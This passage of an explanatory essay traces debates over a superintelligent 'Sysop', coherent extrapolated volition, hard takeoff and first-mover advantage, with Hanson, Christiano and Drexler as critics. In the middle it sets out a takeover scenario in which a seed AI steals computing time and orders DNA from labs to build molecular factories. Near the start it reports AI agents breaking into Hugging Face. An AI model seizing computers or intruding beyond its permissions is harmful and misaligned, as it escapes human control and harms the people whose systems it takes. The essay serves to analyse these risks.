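Many Extropians disliked the Sysop for the same reason they disliked governments. In a post headed *Fwd: Earthweb from transadmin*, Eugene Leitl (2000) said that people would "vanish in the maw of the Behemoth". He asked how anyone could guarantee that a mind would keep to its original constraints while its complexity grew by many orders of magnitude. This is still a central problem in AI safety. He also asked what would happen if parts of a Sysop disagreed. A defender of the scenario replied that the parts would no more develop conflicting motives than different laws of arithmetic. But engineers design and test for identical arithmetic, and nobody had shown how to do the same for motives.

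In May 2001 Yudkowsky responded to the general distrust of power by arguing that people rightly fear concentrated power because humans evolved a tendency to abuse it, and that an AI without this tendency might not need the same moral rule. This argument addresses greed and vanity, but not a machine that acquires power because power helps with whatever else it is trying to do. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so without any evolved desire to dominate.

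In August 2001 a critic of the Sysop compared it to an enlightened despot, who fails because no human ruler can get accurate information about what everybody wants. The critic also argued that some threats are undecidable, meaning that no general method can determine in advance whether they are harmful, so a Sysop would have to allow some of them. If it kept everyone within a limited space for safety, it might destroy people who would have survived by spreading out. Another participant replied that a Friendly AI would warn people about dangers it couldn't handle, and that it could stop being a Sysop if the idea turned out badly.

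Leitl added in 2002 that even short-term decisions would require a Sysop to simulate a great many possible actions by a great many people, and he advised Wei Dai to estimate how much computing this would take. A Sysop that only blocked harmful acts as they happened would need much less computing but would stop fewer of them.

How much a ruling intelligence had to interfere would depend on what protection it promised. On SL4, Jeff Bone cited an actuary's estimate that even without disease, old age or violence, people would live only about 600 years on average because of accidents. Protecting people from earthquakes and their own carelessness for thousands of years would require much more interference than protecting them from one another, which might take a few rules.

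Yudkowsky conceded that the Sysop might be unnecessary. *Creating Friendly AI* makes the choice depend on facts, and lists several that would count against a Sysop if true, including that no single entity can be trusted with power. In December 2001 Yudkowsky called the scenario a "prediction" rather than a "decision", and left the choice to the first Friendly superintelligence. This reduced his own role in deciding how the world would be governed, but it conceded little to the critics, because a machine able to decide whether the world should have a ruler already has the power they objected to.

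In *SIAI critique*, Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin accused the Singularity Institute of contempt for the democratic process, based on contempt for the public. He wanted governments to regulate AI, whereas *Creating Friendly AI* had marked regulation with a minus sign in its list of policies. In the criticisms that Yudkowsky answered in May 2003, Hibbard called its neglect of the political process a fundamental error.

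### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

A year later, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) tried to say whose wishes a superintelligence should follow. He thought AI programmers deserved no larger vote than anyone else, so he proposed that the machine work out what humanity as a whole would want.

Yudkowsky began with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky called box B Fred's "volition", because Fred would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky wanted an AI to estimate what everyone would want if they "knew more, thought faster", were more like the people they wished to be, and had grown up further together. The AI would act only where these wishes agreed, which is the meaning of "coherent" in his term "coherent extrapolated volition".

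He used three measures of how far to trust an estimate. *Spread* is how unpredictable the result is, *muddle* is how much a person's wishes contradict one another, and *distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. A strong, clear wish held by 10 percent of people could outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 percent. Preventing something would take less agreement than bringing it about. If humanity's wishes were too chaotic to work out, the attempt was supposed to fail visibly and safely.

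Unlike a Sysop, the process doesn't have to rule permanently. Yudkowsky called it an "initial dynamic", a starting procedure for working out what humanity wants next. The answer might be another superintelligence, a legislature, or nothing. But until then it would be a singleton by Bostrom's definition, with a single output and no rival able to stop it.

Libertarians asked why the AI shouldn't grant each person's wishes separately. Yudkowsky had once been a libertarian who ruled out even the slightest contact without consent, but he was no longer sure. He replied that a collective process could decide to become an individual one, but separate individual processes could never agree to rewrite the rules between them, so any mistake in those rules would last forever. He also doubted that an infant's own wishes would include growing into an adult.

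Another reader worried that 80 percent of humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20 percent. Yudkowsky admitted that this was a real possibility but refused to write a bill of rights into the system, saying that if he chose ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. His safeguard was a possible "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve it or switch the machine off. After a shutdown, programmers might try another design, but he thought more than three attempts would show incompetence.

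The proposal answers part of Hibbard's complaint because it counts everybody, but nobody votes. Yudkowsky thought that when one person acts for another, an informed refusal should settle the matter. He didn't apply this rule to the AI, which could overrule what people say now if it predicted that they would regret it later. A citizen who objected would have no way to show that the machine had misjudged them, and Yudkowsky suggested that silence might be a suitable response to such objections. He expected people to vote directly once they had become wise enough, but the machine would judge when they were ready.

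He also worried that speculation would distract people from the technical work. Anyone who wanted to argue on SL4 about what the process would decide had to donate to the Singularity Institute, at $10 for 48 hours or $1,000 for a pass until the Singularity. Members could still point out problems for free, but they had to pay to discuss what the process would do, which is the most natural test of a proposed ruler.

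### One failure ruins everything

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the most practical objection to these plans in 2012. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1* sets out his view that any AI built to maximise a "Friendly" goal would be extraordinarily dangerous. The Singularity Institute might succeed in making the machine vastly intelligent but wrongly believe that it had got the goal right. The more intelligent the machine was, the more damage a mistake in its goal would do.

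This problem gets worse over time. In March 2001 Jim Fehlinger asked Yudkowsky what would happen if a Sysop changed in some unforeseen way over eternity and needed correcting. Today, a badly governed state has neighbours whose success gives its people a model for reform and whose discoveries eventually reach it. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could get some of these benefits by preserving a variety of societies inside itself. That would help with a bad economic policy in one region, but not with a failure of the agency at the top, which would decide whether the variety continued.

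The Last Judge is similarly limited, because the person who checks the machine before it starts must rely on the machine's own prediction of what will happen. Yudkowsky accepted that the programmers would at some point set the AI irrevocably in motion. His best defence was that refusing to build it was also risky, because less careful people would build one anyway. This repeats Vinge's argument about competition, which is strongest if nobody can stop those people.

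### What Yudkowsky withdrew

Yudkowsky soon revised these plans. He marked much of *The Plan to Singularity* as obsolete once the Singularity Institute existed. In 2004, he wrote that as a teenager he had made a huge philosophical mistake by assuming that a powerful enough self-improving mind would become good without help.

Two days after writing the essay that proposed coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky decided that he had confused a way of asking what humanity wants with a description of a pleasant place to live. He demoted his rules about how much agreement the AI would need but kept the central idea, though he warned that he might scrap it in 2005. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* is therefore a little misleading when it reports that he considered the proposal obsolete almost immediately. It also gives the more serious difficulties, that nobody knows how to build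 such a system and that human values may not converge.

His picture of the ruler also became gentler. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, from his 2008 debate with Hanson, he imagined a superintelligence that set up better rules for the world, faded into the background and vanished when people no longer needed it. He denied that this was a god ruling over everyone, but it would still have to be supreme long enough to set the rules.

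By 2025 Yudkowsky was calling for a worldwide ban on superintelligence. *The Sysop and the Cassandra* (2025), a blog post responding to publicity for his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contrasts this with a talk its author remembers from about 2001, in which Yudkowsky proposed the Sysop to an audience of five. He still thinks the world needs a way to stop anyone from building a dangerous AI, but he now wants governments to do this by agreement instead of leaving it to a superintelligence.

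## Whether the first self-improving AI would outrun its rivals

In his plans for a ruling machine, Yudkowsky assumed that the first superintelligence would have no rivals. If five had appeared in the same month, none could have become the operating system of the Solar System without first dealing with the other four. Step 4 of the larger claim is meant to rule out that case. According to this step, a machine able to improve itself would turn a lead of months, or even days, into one that nobody could close.

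### From nanotechnology to seed AI

The argument began with nanotechnology. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Eric Drexler described assemblers that could copy themselves. If one assembler took 1,000 seconds to build another, and each copy did the same, there would be more than 68 billion of them after ten hours, provided the raw materials lasted. Automated engineering systems would design things for them to build. Drexler thought the first state to have both, the "leading force", could create a decisive army faster than any state in history. He hoped democracies would develop them first and use their lead to build defences.

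*Unbounding the Future*, a 1991 book by Drexler and two co-authors, includes a scenario in its chapter "Policy and Prospects" in which a Japanese laboratory builds the first assembler and keeps its methods quiet. The secrecy "scarcely delays the diffusion" of the technology. Once funding agencies everywhere know that an assembler is possible, they pay for projects of their own, and a French laboratory soon succeeds with a somewhat different design. The scenario is fictional, but it shows how rivals can learn from a public success that a problem is solvable, even when the methods stay secret. The Japanese laboratory could still win if it turned its assemblers into power before the French one caught up.

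Yudkowsky applied the argument to software. In *General Intelligence and Seed AI* (2001), he suggested that a seed AI might have a built-in sense for computer code, much as people have a visual cortex for images. He expected a hard takeoff because software can change much faster than factories or brains.

Yudkowsky illustrated the difference in 2013 with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron led to 1.0006 new ones on average, so the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes, and Fermi had time to shut the reactor down after 28 minutes. The number grew that slowly only because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons were released late. If each neutron had led to 1.0006 new ones without counting the late ones, he wrote, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. The fourteen doublings that took 28 minutes would have taken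 1.4 seconds.

A seed AI would be "prompt critical" in this sense if it could improve itself without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory. In Yudkowsky's scenario, it would rewrite its own software, then buy or steal time on other computers. By the time those gains ran out, it would be clever enough to predict protein structures. It would email DNA sequences to laboratories, some of which deliver within 72 hours, and use the resulting proteins to build molecular factories.

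One part of this scenario has since happened on its own. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the structures of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments, and no molecular factories followed. Yudkowsky could fairly reply that AlphaFold isn't a general intelligence and has no plans. But its example suggests that going from predicting a protein's shape to building an industry out of proteins is harder than the scenario implies.

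In 2005 Bostrom suggested that a leader could hold its rivals back "especially in technological areas essential for its security". In *Superintelligence* (2014) he defined a decisive strategic advantage more strictly, as a lead large enough for complete world domination. Whether a project gained one would depend partly on the speed of the takeoff. Two projects would probably not go through a takeoff at the same time if it lasted hours or days, but many would if it lasted decades. If it lasted months or years, projects might or might not overlap, because in past races for strategic technologies the second country had usually followed the first by a few months to a few years.

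### What a six-month lead amounts to

Suppose two projects follow the same path six months apart, and their ability doubles every year. The leader is then 1.4 times as able as the follower, a modest advantage. When the leader reaches a certain level of ability, its self-improvement loop starts working and its ability doubles every month. Six months later the follower reaches the same level and speeds up too.

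| Months since the leader sped up | Leader's ability | Follower's ability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.75 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.84 | 9.5 |
| 6 | 64 | 1 | 64 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 64 | 64 |

The follower stays six months behind throughout, but more progress fits into those six months. Ord therefore thinks self-improvement would widen the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind, and make a winner-take-all contest more likely. If each doubling also took less time than the last, the ratio would keep growing instead of settling at 64.

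If the leader runs out of easy improvements after three months, its ability stays at 8, and the follower catches up at month nine. If the follower can copy every improvement after one month, the leader is never more than twice as able. So the argument requires the leader to continue improving itself and to keep its ideas secret.

As Ord points out, many models of self-improvement measure how efficiently an AI uses computers, so a ratio of 64 might mean that the same machines can run 64 times as many artificial researchers. That wouldn't make the leader 64 times as powerful. Those researchers could design weapons, but somebody or something would still have to make them, and the follower may already have weapons that work. A country with nuclear missiles in submarines wouldn't lose them just because a rival's research became more productive. Step 4 therefore needs the extra premise that the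 leader can turn research into control of the physical world before others respond.

The leader's rivals might respond early. In a paper on nanotechnology and security published by the Foresight Institute, Mark Gubrud argued that openly deploying such advanced weapons would alarm the countries that lacked them. He expected rearmament and war to begin well before the leader had completed its advantage. If he is right, a leading state would have to hide its progress or risk an attack. Drexler has moved toward this view. In *Coercive Cooperation* he argues that deep uncertainty makes an AI arms race risky for every side.

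The clearest historical case is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons, which lasted 49 months, from July 1945 to August 1949. The United States used neither force nor threats to stop the Soviet bomb. Bostrom attributed this to human governments being cautious, divided and answerable to people who don't want another war, and argued that an AI with simple goals might have none of these inhibitions. That is plausible, but the United States also lacked the means for an easy victory. It had few bombs in the first years, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Europe, so even a four-year lead was not clearly decisive.

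### UberTool and Engelbart

The longest argument about this question was the 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky on Overcoming Bias. They exchanged a few posts in June and many more in November and December. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects these posts, along with guest posts by the economist James Miller and by Carl Shulman. "Foom" is slang for a hard takeoff.

Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, that few events would matter as much, and that some people should be working on how to make it friendly. Hanson expected it to come from emulations, his word for uploaded minds, in two to six decades. Yudkowsky thought programmers were more likely to write an AI directly. They disagreed most about how likely it was that one hand-coded system would go, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly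 powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1 percent and guessed that Yudkowsky put it above 10 percent.

Hanson began by imagining a company called UberTool that is looking for investors. Its tools are unusually good at improving one another. Tool A helps its engineers improve tool B, B helps them improve C, and C helps them improve A. UberTool plans to keep its main improvements to itself until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of success.

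Hanson's real example was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 Engelbart showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco the mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and email. He understood the most powerful invention of the century earlier and in more detail than almost anyone, and he had a skilled team trying to do what UberTool planned. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Hanson doubted that traveling forward in time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much. Useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and those accumulate among a large community of builders and users.

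Yudkowsky found the comparison between a computer mouse and a self-improving AI "flabbergasting". Engelbart's tools made his engineers a little faster but left their brains unchanged, so each gain contributed very little to the next. This difference doesn't answer Hanson's other point, that an AI might also depend on thousands of small insights, most of them made elsewhere.

Hanson and Yudkowsky's most useful exchange, which was also unusually friendly, was about Hanson's list of conditions that determine how far the best competitor in any field gets ahead of the others. The gap is larger when competitors start with unequal resources, when early wins make later ones easier, and when quality depends on a few crucial choices. It is smaller when competitors need supplies from one another, share technical standards, or can see what the others are doing. Yudkowsky accepted every item and added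 some, including how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work. He also pointed out that an AI that seized poorly defended computers could deny them to other AIs. After this, they disagreed about which conditions would hold for AI, a question people can at least look for evidence on.

### Growth modes and the break with history

Hanson's main evidence came from economic history. In his account, steady growth has given way to much faster growth several times: with animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. He estimated elsewhere that the world economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years among foragers and every 900 years among farmers, and that it now doubles about every 15 years. If the next transition resembled the earlier ones, it would take a few years at most, and the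 economy would then double in between a week and a month.

Hanson was the sceptic in the debate, yet he forecast very fast growth. With monthly doubling, a six-month lead is a factor of 64, and with weekly doubling it is about 67 million. He must therefore have been relying on the whole economy growing together, rather than on slow growth, to prevent a takeover. He observed that each transition had been less lopsided than the one before. The first form of life eliminated every trace of any rival, whereas farming and industry spread to people who hadn't invented them, mainly because information had come to leak much more easily.

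Much of Britain's industrial knowledge leaked abroad, but it spread unevenly. Britain forbade skilled textile workers to emigrate, but Samuel Slater left anyway in 1789 with the designs memorized and soon had spinning machines running in Rhode Island. By the end of the nineteenth century, Germany and the United States had caught up with Britain. India and China had not, and Britain ruled India and defeated China in war. Britain's decades-long industrial lead gave it enormous power over distant societies but did not prevent its closest competitors from catching up.

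Yudkowsky objected to Hanson's method because he thought it unsafe to extend a trend past a change in whatever had been producing it. Every number in Hanson's series since the first humans came from brains running at about the same speed. Yudkowsky wrote that he would be "downright indignant" if engineers began to think a million times faster and progress didn't speed up. He wouldn't say how much it would speed up, because he thought his theory supported only loose, qualitative conclusions.

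Asked how surprised he would be if the pattern failed, Hanson put the probability of failure at between a quarter and a half. He was using the series as a starting point, and it includes too few transitions to be much more than that. He also complained, reasonably, that economists had tested their ideas about innovation on many cases over decades, while Yudkowsky was relying on concepts he had largely developed himself. Yudkowsky replied that nothing in the past is similar enough. That reply protects his view from Hanson's evidence, but it also leaves him with almost no evidence for it.

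### Rewriting the part that does the work

Yudkowsky argued that the past would be a poor guide to self-improving AI. He distinguished what makes improvements from what gets improved. Natural selection produced cats, but cats don't make natural selection work better. Scientists have improved science, but with brains much like those of the first farmers. In each case, most of the improvement came from a "protected" level that its own products hardly changed. The rare exceptions, such as the evolution of sex, changed the pace of everything that followed. An AI that could rewrite itself would have no protected level. Yudkowsky expected it either to achieve very little, like a chimpanzee told to redesign its own brain, or to improve explosively.

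Some people replied that each small gain might take exponentially more rewriting. Yudkowsky answered that, under roughly constant selection pressure, later improvements in our ancestors' brains had not taken exponentially longer than earlier ones. He repeated the argument in 2013, saying that it didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. The comparison depends on treating the two steps as roughly equal gains in intelligence, and nobody knows how to measure such gains.

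Hanson tried to test the theory against history, reasoning that if it were right, the largest jumps in growth should coincide with changes to the protected level. He took five dramatic events from the fossil record, between 3.8 and 0.6 billion years ago, and found that perhaps two fitted Yudkowsky's second rank of importance and none fitted the first. Writing appeared at about the same time as farming but can't plausibly have caused it, since few people could write and their writing didn't help anyone grow crops. He thought industry had come more from networks of specialists than from a scientific way of thinking, which had appeared many times before without much effect.

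Yudkowsky felt that Hanson had overinterpreted him. He said farming hadn't crossed his mind when he was thinking about major innovations, and gave a new sequence in which farming led to surplus crops, then cities, then writing. Hanson asked why anyone should expect such a change to cause the next acceleration if such changes had no clear relation to past accelerations. Yudkowsky never answered this very well. His best reply would probably have been that no earlier change went deep enough to count, but in that case the historical examples don't support his theory either.

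Hanson also argued in the same post that being able to change every part of yourself doesn't give you the wisdom to make useful changes. This argument looks stronger now than it did in 2008. Yudkowsky was imagining a program that could read its own source code, but the abilities of today's systems are stored in billions or trillions of numbers produced by training. An AI could change any of these numbers but would have very little idea which changes would help, so in practice it has to improve the training method and train again.

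### Would the ideas leak?

Yudkowsky's dialogue "Surprised by Brains" imagines a Believer and a Skeptic discussing early humans before anyone had seen what an intelligent species could do. The Skeptic argues that because chimpanzees share 95 percent of their genes with these early humans, they should be 95 percent as good at trading ideas and should keep up. The Skeptic also cites the economic principle of comparative advantage, under which you can gain by trading with people who are worse than you at everything. The Believer answers that explaining an idea to a chimpanzee would take more effort than anything the chimpanzee could offer in return would be worth.

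The dialogue is funny and a good warning against dismissing something because it sounds absurd. It is weaker as an argument because the reader already knows who wins. When the Skeptic asks why such a small difference should matter so much, the Believer offers several possible mechanisms, including learning that compounds during childhood and a critical threshold inherent in thinking, but admits that they are hard to separate.

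Hanson replied that chimpanzees fell behind because genes can't cross between species. Other species couldn't copy early humans' better brain, so it could spread only as humans multiplied. Among humans, inventions have spread by imitation and conversation as well as by conquest. He asked what barrier would stop future innovations from spreading in the same way.

Yudkowsky thought the answer was obvious. The innovations would be improvements to an AI's own mind, and people couldn't install better cortical algorithms or faster neurons in themselves. Even if AIs traded such improvements with one another, which he considered unlikely, humans couldn't take part. But Hanson was asking about a world with several AIs. He wanted to know why one machine's discoveries wouldn't soon reach the others, and why an unfriendly machine wouldn't trade instead of going to war.

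Yudkowsky and Hanson were addressing different questions here. Yudkowsky was mostly explaining why people would lose to AI. Hanson could largely accept this, since he himself expected emulations to dominate the economy, but he was asking why one AI would beat all the others. Yudkowsky's argument about chimpanzees would still hold if humans fell hopelessly behind a thousand competing machines and none of those machines beat the rest.

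Miller focused on politics. He expected people to see human-level "bots" coming years in advance. A group with 300 million dollars could prove that its bot worked by renting about 3 billion dollars' worth of hardware for a thousand hours. He thought governments would then spend trillions, and the United States and China might each take huge risks for fear of losing. Hanson objected that nobody had to treat this as a race or a total war. Miller asked him to consider what John von Neumann, who had favoured a first strike on the Soviet Union, would do. Belief in step 4 can therefore make conflict more likely, whether or not the belief is true.

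Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about what intelligence consists of. Yudkowsky thought that once someone had the deep insights, much of the rest would follow. Hanson doubted that there was any one key. He thought a mind was useful mainly because it knew a lot, and he admired Cyc, a project whose staff had spent over twenty years typing common-sense facts into a computer. If he was right, no small team could leap ahead, because no single discovery would help it enough.

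Neither man changed the other's mind. They repeated the debate in person at the trading firm Jane Street in June 2011, and Hanson returned to it in 2014, according to Dai and Crowley's wiki article *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, which is named after the book. In a post on Econlib, one economist agreed with Hanson that any superintelligence would arrive gradually and without a dramatic first-mover advantage, but he was more surprised that Hanson thought superintelligence plausible at all.

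### Local and distributed explosions

In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky made the central point of disagreement clearer than most of the 2008 posts had. In an "intelligence combustion", a view he attributed to Hanson, a single AI is tiny compared with an economy of seven billion people. Nearly all the progress it benefits from happens elsewhere, so AI improves everywhere at about the same rate. In a local intelligence explosion, one AI's work on itself comes to contribute more to its progress than the rest of the world does. The "agency" that improves itself this way needn't be a single program, since Yudkowsky used the word to include well-coordinated groups.

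How soon one AI could match the research capacity of the rest of the world depends heavily on its growth rate. Suppose it starts with a millionth of everyone else's capacity, and theirs doubles every year. If the AI's capacity doubles every month, it draws level in about 22 months. If it doubles every six months, it needs about 20 years, which leaves plenty of time for others to copy it, regulate it or switch it off. Hanson's 2008 summary of Yudkowsky's case included the claim that the system with the faster growth rate always wins eventually. That is mathematically correct if the rates last, but most of the disagreement is about how long it would take.

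In his essay *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, argued that the change would probably be gradual. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. World output now takes roughly 20 to 25 years to double, so even a slow takeoff would be the fastest growth in history. He thought a slow takeoff would also transform the world earlier than a fast one, because powerful but imperfect AI would already be having large effects.

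His central argument was that an AI that is mediocre at improving itself will exist before one that is excellent at it. Companies have a strong incentive to build and sell the mediocre version. By the time the excellent one arrives, its rivals will already be using AI that is nearly as good.

Christiano also had a better answer to the chimpanzee argument than Hanson did. Evolution had not selected chimpanzees for skill at technology or at accumulating culture. When those abilities began to help our ancestors survive and reproduce, selection started to favour them and progress looked sudden. AI developers, by contrast, aim at useful abilities from the start and measure them constantly, so they are less likely to leave an easy and enormous improvement undiscovered until the last moment. They could still miss one, especially if an ability has little use below some threshold.

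The weakest part of Christiano's case, as a reply to step 4, is that he measured the takeoff by economic output. Companies need time to put a new system to work, and regulators may forbid some uses, so a laboratory could make very rapid internal progress while the economy hardly moved. Gradual growth across the world also doesn't guarantee small gaps between laboratories. If AI ability doubles every two months in every laboratory, there is no sudden jump, but a laboratory six months ahead is still eight times as able as the next one.

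### How close the race has been

Leads at the frontier of AI have so far been short. Epoch AI, a research organisation, counted 17 changes of leader between February 2024 and June 2026, with a median lead of about seven weeks. The average was also about seven weeks, which suggests that there weren't a few much longer leads. Open models, which anyone can download and run, have been about four months behind the best systems.

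In September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and kept the method secret. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which was about as good on many tests, and published both the model and an account of its training. Much as in the 1991 story about assemblers, competitors learned from a public demonstration what was possible and found their own way to do it.

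Five of the conditions on Hanson's 2008 list are easy to check for today's AI industry. The last row of the table is a condition Yudkowsky proposed, which Hanson left off his list because he wasn't sure he understood it.

| Condition | Effect on the gap | The industry now |
|---|---|---|
| Information leaks | Smaller | Researchers change employers, publish papers and study rival products |
| Shared standards | Smaller | Most leading systems are transformers, a neural network design that Google published in 2017 |
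| Firms need each other's inputs | Smaller | Most developers depend on a few chip makers and cloud companies |
| Firms own shares in each other | Smaller | Google is an investor in its competitor Anthropic |
| Unequal resources | Larger | Only a few companies can pay for the largest training runs |
| Output becomes input | Larger | AI already does part of the work of building its successors |

Most of this favours Hanson. He was right, at least so far, that ideas would leak and that many developers would advance together. But he was wrong, or at least unlucky, about which methods would succeed. Emulations haven't arrived, and Cyc's hand-entered knowledge had little to do with the systems that succeeded. A fairly simple architecture with a great deal of data and computing power produced broad abilities, which is closer to Yudkowsky's few deep insights than to Hanson's long accumulation of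 parts. Yudkowsky didn't foresee this either. He has since conceded that deep learning became more general, and did so faster and earlier, than he had expected when he argued with Hanson.

These data can't settle step 4, because they all come from before what Bostrom's 2014 book calls the *crossover*, the point at which a system's own work contributes more to its improvement than everyone else's does. By Anthropic's own figures, people were still directing most of the company's research in August 2026. The evidence on leads therefore comes from a contest between groups of human researchers who read the same papers and apply for jobs at rival labs.

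After the crossover, less knowledge might leak to rivals. Artificial researchers don't resign and join a competitor. A company whose AI made the important discoveries would have fewer employees who understood them, and it could stop selling its best system, which would keep rivals from studying what it does. Spies could still steal the model itself, and that might become the main way knowledge spreads.

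A close race would still matter, because it determines how far ahead the leader is when its AI starts improving itself. Seven weeks is a small lead by the standards of the 2008 debate. If ability doubled every month from then on, the leader would be about three times as able as a developer seven weeks behind and 16 times as able as one four months behind. If ability doubled every week, the leader would be 128 times as able as the first developer and well over 100,000 times as able as the second. How reassuring the Epoch figures are therefore depends on a growth rate that nobody can yet measure.

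The leader could be held back by a shortage of computing power for experiments, since having better ideas doesn't give it more chips. A rival with more computers might even overtake it. Governments that saw a gap opening could also seize the leading project or help the others.

If self-improvement had started to separate the leader from the rest, the same developer would probably stay in front for longer. Epoch's count shows no sign of that up to June 2026. But the rankings mostly cover systems that companies have made available, and OpenAI has since published mathematics produced by a system it has not made available. A company that kept its best system for its own research could be extending its real lead even as it dropped in the public rankings.

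## The view that superhuman intelligence would be many systems

People who debate how far ahead the first superhuman AI would get treat each AI as a separate competitor. Other writers doubt that superhuman intelligence will belong to separate systems. They expect it to arise among many systems, often together with people, much as a city or a scientific field can do things that none of its members could do alone.

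### Networks, global brains and copied minds

One of the four routes to superhuman intelligence in Vinge's 1993 essay was a large computer network that "wakes up" together with its users. He also expected strongly superhuman minds to communicate far faster than people can by speech or writing. They could then copy and merge pieces of themselves, and grow or shrink to suit a problem, so there might be no definite answer to how many of them existed. Vinge wondered whether connection speed could be used to tell self from others, so that two minds joined by a very fast link would count as nearly one.

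Francis Heylighen, who studies self-organising systems in Brussels, tried to describe how a network might think. *References on the Global Brain / Superorganism* lists a 1996 paper in which he and Johan Bollen proposed ways the World Wide Web could learn. One was spreading activation, in which activity at one point of a network passes along its links to related points. If software strengthened the links people followed often and weakened the rest, the web would gradually reflect what its users found relevant, even though none of them had tried to teach it.

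In a later paper, *The Global Superorganism*, Heylighen (2007) described all of society as a living system with a metabolism and a nervous system. He set up a Global Brain Institute with a donation from the Yuri Milner Foundation, according to *Global Brain and the Future Information Society*, a page from his research centre, CLEA.

In *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), Heylighen also replied to Chalmers's version of the intelligence explosion. He argued that intelligence depends on constant contact with the world through senses and actions, so it can't arise inside a closed system. He concluded that superhuman intelligence could emerge only from a network of people, computers and other technologies. This is a good objection to the idea of a program that improves itself in isolation, but it is much weaker against an AI that can run experiments, use the internet and operate machines,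 because that AI has contact with the world and could still belong to a single owner.

The global brain also fits awkwardly into the case for many systems, because a brain is one thing. *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, a history of the idea, divides earlier versions into those that imagined a social organism, a universal store of knowledge, or a new level of consciousness. The organism and the new consciousness sound at least as unified as anything in Yudkowsky's plans. But a 1995 paper concluded that humanity wasn't yet a superorganism and faced serious obstacles to further integration.

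Robin Hanson described a future with many competing minds rather than a single AI. In *If Uploads Come First*, a 1994 article for *Extropy* magazine, he asked what would happen if people learned to copy minds into computers before anybody could write a human-level AI. Copying a trained worker would then be fast and cheap. If running an upload costs $10 a day and its work earns $200, each new copy makes a profit of $190 a day, so people keep making copies until competition among the copies pushes the wage down to nearly $10.

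Hanson expected total wealth to rise even as wages fell. He also expected evolution to strongly shape human values again, because uploads who were willing to copy themselves would soon outnumber those who weren't. Most uploads would come to value life even when it was hard or short. Nobody rules this world or plans the result, so a future with many minds may turn out badly even without a tyrant. Bostrom later hoped that a singleton could control this kind of evolutionary drift.

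### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler had once expected the first state with nanotechnology to gain a decisive lead. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he gave a very different account of how AI would advance. He argued that progress in AI will gradually automate and speed up every human task, including the parts of AI research that people still do, and will therefore gradually automate and speed up AI research as a whole.

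This produces recursive improvement, but no program has to rewrite itself. One system might search for better neural network designs, a second test them, and a third check the results for safety. The enterprise improves as a whole, just as a machine-tool industry makes better machine tools without any lathe redesigning itself.

Drexler called the result comprehensive AI services, a collection of systems that could together do any task, including developing new services. In his slides for a workshop that January, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), he wrote that "comprehensive" serves the same purpose as "general" in "artificial general intelligence".

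Drexler's main example was translation. A superhuman translator would need deep knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology, but its only job would be to turn one text into another, so it would not need to plan for the future or acquire resources. It also would not need to learn while it worked, because its developers could collect experience from millions of uses, build an improved version separately, and test it before release. Drexler thought that an agent free to transform itself would be harder to build than such services and would add little of value. If somebody built one anyway, superintelligent security services would already exist to constrain it.

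This last point bears on step 4, the claim that the first self-improving machine will outpace all the others. On Drexler's account, that machine would arrive late and face strong opposition.

Drexler was partly right. AI systems now do much of the work of building their successors, as part of a company's research rather than by modifying themselves. But he underestimated the demand for agents. Someone who wants to make money, for example, would pay for a system that looks for opportunities for weeks without supervision, and by 2026 the leading companies were competing to sell agents. He also thought the best way to build broad abilities was to combine specialized parts, but a single large model now translates, writes code and plans.

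His proposal also doesn't specify who would own the services. If one company owned nearly all of them, it could have the decisive advantage that Bostrom feared, even if none of its systems had any ambitions. Drexler was aware of this sort of problem, and wrote that his approach shifts attention from what AI systems might choose to do towards what people might choose to do with them.

### From primate groups to a city of agents

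Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas made a more ambitious version of the argument in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, published in *Science* in March 2026. They argue that the next great rise in intelligence will be "plural, social, and deeply entangled" with human beings. All three work with a Google research team, and Evans is also at the University of Chicago.

Evans and colleagues conclude from history that each earlier "intelligence explosion" created a new social unit rather than a better individual mind. In their account, intelligence among primates rose with the size of social groups rather than with the difficulty of the habitat. Language then let people build on what earlier generations knew. Writing, law and bureaucracy produced institutions that could plan over longer periods than any of their members could. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't understand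 what the accounts did for the economy, so in that respect the system was more intelligent than he was.

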